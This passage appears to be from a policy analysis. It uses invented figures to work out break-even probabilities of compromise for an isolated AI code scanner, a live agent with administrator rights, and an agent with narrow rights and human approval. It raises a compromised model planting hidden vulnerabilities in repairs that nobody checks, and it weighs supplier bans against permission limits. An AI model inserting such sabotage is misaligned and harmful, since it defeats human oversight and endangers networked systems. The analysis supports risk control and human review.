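The verdict on each use depends on its break-even chance of compromise, the yearly chance at which expected harm cancels out the benefit:

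**break-even chance = (savings − cost of precautions) ÷ harm from a compromise.**

The table uses invented figures and adds a third option, in which the live agent has narrower permissions and needs approval for consequential actions.

| Use | Savings per year | Cost of precautions per year | Harm from a compromise | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning code on an isolated machine | $2m | $0.5m | $2m | 75% |
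| Live agent with administrator rights | $4m | None | $100m | 4% |
| Live agent with narrow rights and human approval | $2.5m | $0.8m | $20m | 8.5% |

The agent with administrator rights saves the most money, but it is worth using only if the chance of compromise is below 4% a year. Nobody can estimate that chance well enough to distinguish 3% from 5%. The isolated scanner is worth using unless a compromise is more likely than not, so the agency can approve it without a good estimate. Narrower permissions and human approval make the live agent easier to justify, though it still requires much more confidence than the scanner does.

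The scanner's result depends on people checking the repairs. If the agency installed them unchecked, a compromised model could put a hidden vulnerability into software that runs throughout the network, even though the model's own machine was isolated. If that raised the harm to $40 million, the break-even chance would fall to 5%, even with no spending on precautions.

Switching to an equally capable rival wouldn't change any row of the table. It would help only if the rival were less likely to be compromised, and even a large difference in that likelihood would hardly matter for the scanner. A ban on one supplier removes its scanner as well as its live agent, but still lets the agency give a rival's model administrator rights. A rule that let any tested model scan code in isolation, but gave none of them administrator rights, would deal with the larger danger and keep most of the benefit.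 Both procurement statutes require officials to rule out less intrusive measures of this kind before they exclude a supplier.
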